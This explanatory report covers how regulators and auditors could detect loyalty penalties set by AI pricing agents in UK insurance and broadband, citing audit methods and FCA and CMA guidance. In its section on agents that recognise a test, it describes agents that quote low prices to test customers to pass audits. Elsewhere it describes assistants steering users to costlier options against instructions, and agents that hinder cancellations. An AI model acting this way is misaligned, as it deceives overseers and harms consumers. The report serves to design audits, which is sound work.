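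A regulator could limit the spread of prices directly, without defining groups of customers. In *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose capping either the difference between the highest and lowest price or the ratio of the highest margin to the lowest. The example agent's highest and lowest prices differ by £30, and its highest and lowest margins are £50 and £20, a ratio of 2.5. A £10 cap on the price difference would force the agent to change at least one price, even if the auditor had not discovered how it recognised inert customers.

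The agent could comply by quoting either £120 and £130 or £140 and £150. Xu and colleagues prove that, for several common patterns of demand, tighter caps generally leave customers better off in total and the seller worse off. Some people who would have bought at the lowest price drop out, so the combined benefit to customers and seller falls. Their model assumes a monopolist with the same cost for every customer. In insurance, the regulator would have to cap the difference in margins instead, because capping the difference in prices would stop firms from charging more for a higher risk.

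## Where the audits fall short and what could be added

The audits of the motor insurer's agent worked under favourable conditions. The agent quoted one of two prices, the signal it used was a choice on a form, and the auditor knew each customer's expected claims. An audit of an agent that haggles over a broadband contract may have none of these advantages. The agent may also change after the audit, or treat test customers differently from real ones. Most of these problems could be fixed, but the fixes have their own weaknesses.

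### Prices that emerge from a conversation

The British price cap compares a renewal price with what the same person would pay as a new customer. When an agent haggles, that new-customer price doesn't exist until the agent has negotiated it. Suppose a renewing customer gets an opening offer of £150, complains that it is much more than last year, and settles at £140. A new customer could not have made that complaint, so no real conversation shows what this person would have paid as a new customer.

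An auditor could replay the conversation with a copy of the agent, marking the account as new and removing references to earlier years. This works for the opening offer, but the customer's recorded replies may not make sense after that. If the copy opens at £120, a customer whose recorded reply asks for £140 would be asking to pay more. The auditor could instead have a language model play the customer, with fixed instructions on how hard to bargain. The result would depend on how closely the simulated customer resembled a real one.

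A simpler fix is to set a price ceiling before the conversation starts. A separate program calculates the standard new-customer price, and the agent may not quote above it. Prices could still end up unequal. If everyone starts at £150, and new customers bargain down to an average of £125 and renewing customers to £145, renewing customers pay £20 more even though no quote exceeds the ceiling. The regulator would therefore also have to compare final prices by customer tenure.

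### Signals that no data field records

The signal may lie in what a customer says, such as whether they mention a rival's price, rather than in any field of the firm's database. The headphone-shopping experiment suggests that deleting remarks about money would not remove the signal.

If the firm keeps transcripts, an auditor can have a second language model label each one for features such as a mention of a rival or an urgent deadline, then add these labels to the regression of margins on tenure. This method finds only the features that somebody thought to look for. Transcripts can also contain details about health, debt and family, so keeping them for years reduces customers' privacy.

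The auditor can often detect a penalty without knowing which signal the agent uses to set prices. Suppose the agent charges £20 more to customers who never mention a rival, and that 70% of long-standing customers and 40% of new ones never do. Long-standing customers then pay £6 more on average, which the auditor could find by comparing final prices. The transcripts would show that customers who don't mention a rival pay £20 more, and would help the auditor check any innocent explanation the firm gave for the £6 difference.

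### Agents that change after the audit

An audit in March is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after the firm retrains it in April. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, warns that checks at a single point in time do not always work well for models whose behaviour drifts.

Saved copies of the model and a log of its quotes let an auditor go back to the version that customers dealt with. When the firm saves a copy, it can calculate the file's hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and give it to an outside body. Changing a single number in the model almost certainly changes the hash, so an auditor can later recalculate it and detect a substitution.

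For a faithful replay, however, the auditor needs the agent's instructions and settings as well as the model, along with its notes on the customer and any outside information it used, such as rivals' prices. A firm that rents its model from an AI company may not have a copy to save, and the supplier may withdraw the version the agent used before the audit. The firm would need a contract that guaranteed access to that version.

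Frequent retraining adds work, but software can do most of it. If the firm retrains its agent every night, testing each version with the 251 quotes per group from the earlier example takes about 183,000 quotes a year. Testing only a sample of versions would take fewer quotes but be less reliable. If 10 of the year's 365 versions charged a loyalty penalty, an auditor who tested 30 at random would have about a 58% chance of picking at least one of them.

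### Recording the prices an agent might have quoted

When an agent chooses prices partly at random, a list of the prices it quoted can fail to show how it treats different customers. For example, a new customer and a long-standing one who cost the same to serve could both happen to get a quote of £150, even if the agent was more likely to quote the long-standing customer a higher price.

| | Chance of £120 | Chance of £150 | Average quote | Actual quote |
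|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | 80% | 20% | £126 | £150 |
| Long-standing customer | 20% | 80% | £144 | £150 |

The actual quotes show no gap, but the recorded chances show that the long-standing customer could expect to pay £18 more.

Researchers have used such records to look for collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high instead of competing. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes an audit that needs no access to the pricing algorithm. In each round of trading, the seller records the price it posted, how much it sold, and the probability it had given to each possible price.

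The audit estimates how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing one price with another. A seller that is competing should have little to gain, because it is already responding to the market as profitably as it can. For each price *p* and alternative *q*, the gain is the average over all rounds of

chance of *p* × [(*q* − cost) × sales at *q* − (*p* − cost) × sales at *p*].

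For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the best alternative and adds up what the seller would have gained by charging those alternatives instead. This total is called calibrated regret. If it stays high, the seller may be holding back from competing.

The auditor cannot observe what the seller would have sold at a price it did not post, so it estimates those sales using the probability that the agent would post each price. If the agent had a 10% chance of posting £8 and sold one item at that price, the auditor counts that sale as ten. Rounds in which the agent posted another price count as zero sales at £8. Over many rounds, the overcounts and undercounts cancel out. For a price the agent never posts, the auditor assumes that sales would have been as high as at the nearest lower price it did use. This is the most cautious assumption, since raising a price should not increase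 sales.

The method needs a lot of data. Suppose there are five possible prices, and the agent posts each one it uses at least 10% of the time. The mathematical guarantee of Hartline and colleagues then requires about 17 million rounds to distinguish a gain of 5% of the highest price from one of 10%, with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but they consider the method better suited to busy online markets. Few insurers sell enough annual policies for the guarantee to apply.

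An agent that charges a loyalty penalty could also pass this audit. In the earlier subscription example, £150 was the most profitable quote for inert customers. An agent that charges this price cannot earn more by changing it, so its regret is zero. The audit is designed to detect sellers that pass up profit, and a loyalty penalty increases profit. A regulator could still use the recorded probabilities to compare the prices that new and long-standing customers face.

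### Costs the regulator does not know

Outside insurance, a regulator may know only a range of possible costs. Hartline and colleagues therefore pass a seller if any cost in the range would make its regret low, but they also show how this test can fail.

In the simulation, two trial-and-error pricing programs competed for a million rounds, with prices on a scale from 0 to 1. The sellers' costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would have charged in the most profitable competitive outcome. The table shows the audit of the first seller, using an illustrative limit of 0.006.

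| Cost the auditor assumes | Estimated regret | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, the true cost | About 0.012 | Fails |
| 0.3 | About 0.003 | Passes |

The seller had given its program the true cost, but the prices looked competitive for a seller with a higher cost. If the regulator's range included 0.3, the seller would pass.

A company can hide a loyalty penalty in the same way. Suppose a broadband company charges long-standing customers £40 a month and new ones £31, and the regulator knows only that a customer costs between £20 and £30 to serve. The company can claim that its long-standing customers cost £30 and its new ones £21. Its margin then appears to be £10 on both, and the £9 penalty looks like a difference in cost.

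To narrow the range, Hartline and colleagues propose investigating what costs are reasonable in that market. They also suggest that regulators could require pricing algorithms from outside suppliers to log the costs they use. These logs are useful evidence because a firm that enters a false cost distorts its own prices. But once regulators rely on the logs, a firm has a reason to overstate the cost of serving loyal customers. A matched test for an identical product avoids this problem because the cost is the same for both customers.

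### Agents that recognise a test

Test customers often have little history on record, request many quotes in a short time and leave without buying. A firm could train its agent to give such customers low prices. An agent could learn to do this by itself if its reward fell after a failed audit. Every test might then produce a quote of £120 while customers who rarely switch paid £150.

The collusion audit avoids this problem by using records of real sales, but its result applies only to those sales. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller passes. That result is fair for past sales but gives little assurance about future ones. Sales records also lack the controlled comparison of a matched test.

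An auditor can combine the two methods. The auditor first sends real requests from the firm's log, unchanged, to a saved copy of the agent and checks that its quotes match those the customers received. If the copy quotes £120 where customers were quoted £150, it may be the wrong version or may recognise the test. Once the quotes match, the auditor can change one fact in a request at a time. A dishonest firm could falsify the log, so the auditor should also compare some entries with customers' renewal letters.

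### Worse terms and harder cancellation

An agent that is banned from charging inert customers more could give them less for the same price. Suppose it sells two drivers a policy each for £150 a year, but sets the excess at £250 for the active customer and £500 for the inert one. If each has a 10% chance a year of making a claim above £500, the inert customer is £25 a year worse off on average.

The auditor can convert such terms into money and add them to the price. This works for an excess, because the insurer estimates how likely a claim is. It is much harder for slow service or a vague exclusion. Some customers choose a high excess to get a lower premium, so the auditor has to compare the options the insurer offered each customer as well as the final policy.

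An agent that handles cancellations could also delay customers who seem likely to give up. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to make sure their agents respect cancellation rights and do not make them hard to exercise. An auditor could measure how long each cancellation takes and what share of customers are still paying a month after asking to leave. If 25% of inert customers were still paying, compared with 5% of active ones, the auditor would need to read a sample of the conversations, because some customers may have stayed for a good offer.

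### Firms that use similar models

Auditing one firm at a time can miss harm that arises when rivals use similar models. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two sellers that each predict whether a customer would pay full price and offer a discount if they predict the customer would not.

Suppose two sellers each predict whether a customer would pay full price, offer a discount to those they think wouldn't, and are right 70% of the time. A customer who would pay full price then has a 30% chance of a mistaken discount from each seller. If the sellers' errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one discount is 51%. If both use the same model, they make the same errors and the chance falls to 30%. Customers who cannot afford full price are also worse off, because the chance that both sellers refuse them a discount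 rises from 9% to 30%. Each seller's own records look the same whether or not the sellers share a model.

Jo and colleagues prove that, in their model, customers are worse off the more closely the sellers' errors match. They also find that a seller will sometimes choose a less accurate model because it matches its rival's.

A regulator would have to combine records from several firms to detect this. Mills recommends that the FCA build AI tools that can spot patterns across firms. But two models will often produce similar results because both are accurate, so similar prices alone would not prove that customers had lost out.

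### Proof that an agent followed its rule

A seller could also attach evidence to each quote. It would publish the hash of its pricing program, then use a secure chip or a mathematical proof to show that this program produced the quote from the declared data. Xie distinguishes between proving what the seller's agent knew and proving that it followed its rule, and the two proofs can have opposite effects on the price.

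Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth £100 or £300 to a buyer. The seller's agent identifies the correct value 78% of the time, and the buyer's agent 72% of the time. The buyer's agent insists on keeping a fifth of the estimated value.

| What the buyer's agent knows | Estimated value | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Its own low assessment | £156 | £125 |
| Its own low assessment, plus proof that the seller's agent made a high one | £216 | £173 |

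Proof that the seller's agent kept to a promised price limit protects the buyer from prices above that limit. The proof is honest and the buyer's agent is right to use it, but it lets the seller charge up to £48 more while staying within the limit.

To prevent a loyalty penalty, the seller would have to prove that it followed a rule such as "no renewal price above the new-customer price". Proving that its agent expected the customer to stay would only show why the customer was charged more.

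Sellers may gain from proving restraint. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the buyer's agent responds to the proof by cutting the share of the value it demands from 25% to 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof system. The example shows only that such gains are possible. Xie also finds that sellers may provide too little proof when buyers get most of the benefit, and too much when the proof mainly helps justify high prices.

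The evidence must show what the firm authorised, what data the agent used and whether the declared program ran. Xie's simplest version multiplies the completeness of these three parts, so if each is 90% complete, the evidence covers only 73% of the full claim. Even complete evidence cannot show that the rule is fair. The motor insurer could prove that its agent had correctly followed a rule to charge customers £30 more if they had automatic renewal.

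### Whether buyers' own agents will end the penalty

If an AI assistant compared prices before every renewal and switched when it found a better deal, its owner would no longer pay extra for staying with the same firm. Mills suggests that such agents could help raise low switching rates. Widespread use could change how firms price savings and insurance.

In the model by Coen and colleagues, if the share of passive customers fell from 80% to 20%, the discount for new customers would shrink from about two thirds of the maximum renewal price to about a ninth. Fewer people would pay the penalty, but those who did would still pay the maximum price at renewal, after a smaller opening discount.

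The people who most need help may miss out on AI tools. In research for Mills, one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, not routine renewals. Early users may also be people who already shop around. Mills warns that unequal access to good AI tools could widen existing gaps.

An assistant may also serve its owner badly. Priyanshu and colleagues found that some assistants recommended more expensive options to wealthier users even when told to find the cheapest. In one trial, a user asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. Without personal data, the assistant recommended a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's emails, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

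Nobody had told these assistants to favour expensive options, but a company that earns money from sellers might want its assistant to do so. The CMA warned in March 2026 that AI agents could steer people towards worse deals to benefit the companies behind them (*UK Regulator Warns AI Agents May Exploit Consumers, Not Protect Them*, 2026). In its guidance for businesses, it expects a comparison service that uses an AI agent to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

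A flawed buyer's agent can still be better than none. If a customer would otherwise have renewed at £150, an agent that finds a £130 deal saves them £20, even if it misses one at £120. Buyers' agents will therefore probably reduce the total paid in loyalty penalties. But they are a poor substitute for audits, because they help only the people who use them, and the agents themselves need matched tests.

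### Who answers for an AI agent's prices

Britain's CMA told businesses in its March 2026 guidance that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before using them, have people check their work regularly and correct problems quickly.

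The guidance requires accurate prices and genuine discounts, but it does not cover when it is unfair to charge a loyal customer more. An agent that truthfully quotes £150 to customers who don't shop around and £120 to those who do might comply with the guidance.

The FCA has chosen to rely on its existing rules. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reported that the regulator responded to calls for standards on liability for AI-generated advice by saying two existing frameworks could handle the risks. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including fair value. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers accountable for their parts of the business. FOW (2026), a trade news service, quoted the FCA in June as saying that "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI".

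Mills agreed in July that the framework was sound but expected it to come under strain. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. That duty is fairly clear when a person decides on each AI recommendation. When an agent acts continuously and people only monitor it, as with many pricing agents, the manager is still accountable but may struggle to show meaningful control. Mills also warned that AI may make it harder to tell harmless personalisation from charging customers more for no extra value.

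The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported the regulator's reminder that firms and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers.

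Technology companies could also come under FCA regulation if their products arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). This matters for buyers' assistants. Mills found that about 26% of people trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, but few realise that they can't use the formal routes to compensation if the advice is bad.

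An insurer therefore cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its agent chose the price. It is less clear what a manager must do to show "reasonable steps", and firms told Mills they wanted clearer guidance on this. A manager who had kept each version of the agent, the probability it gave each price and a comparison of final prices by customer tenure would have much better evidence than one who had only the minutes of a pricing committee.
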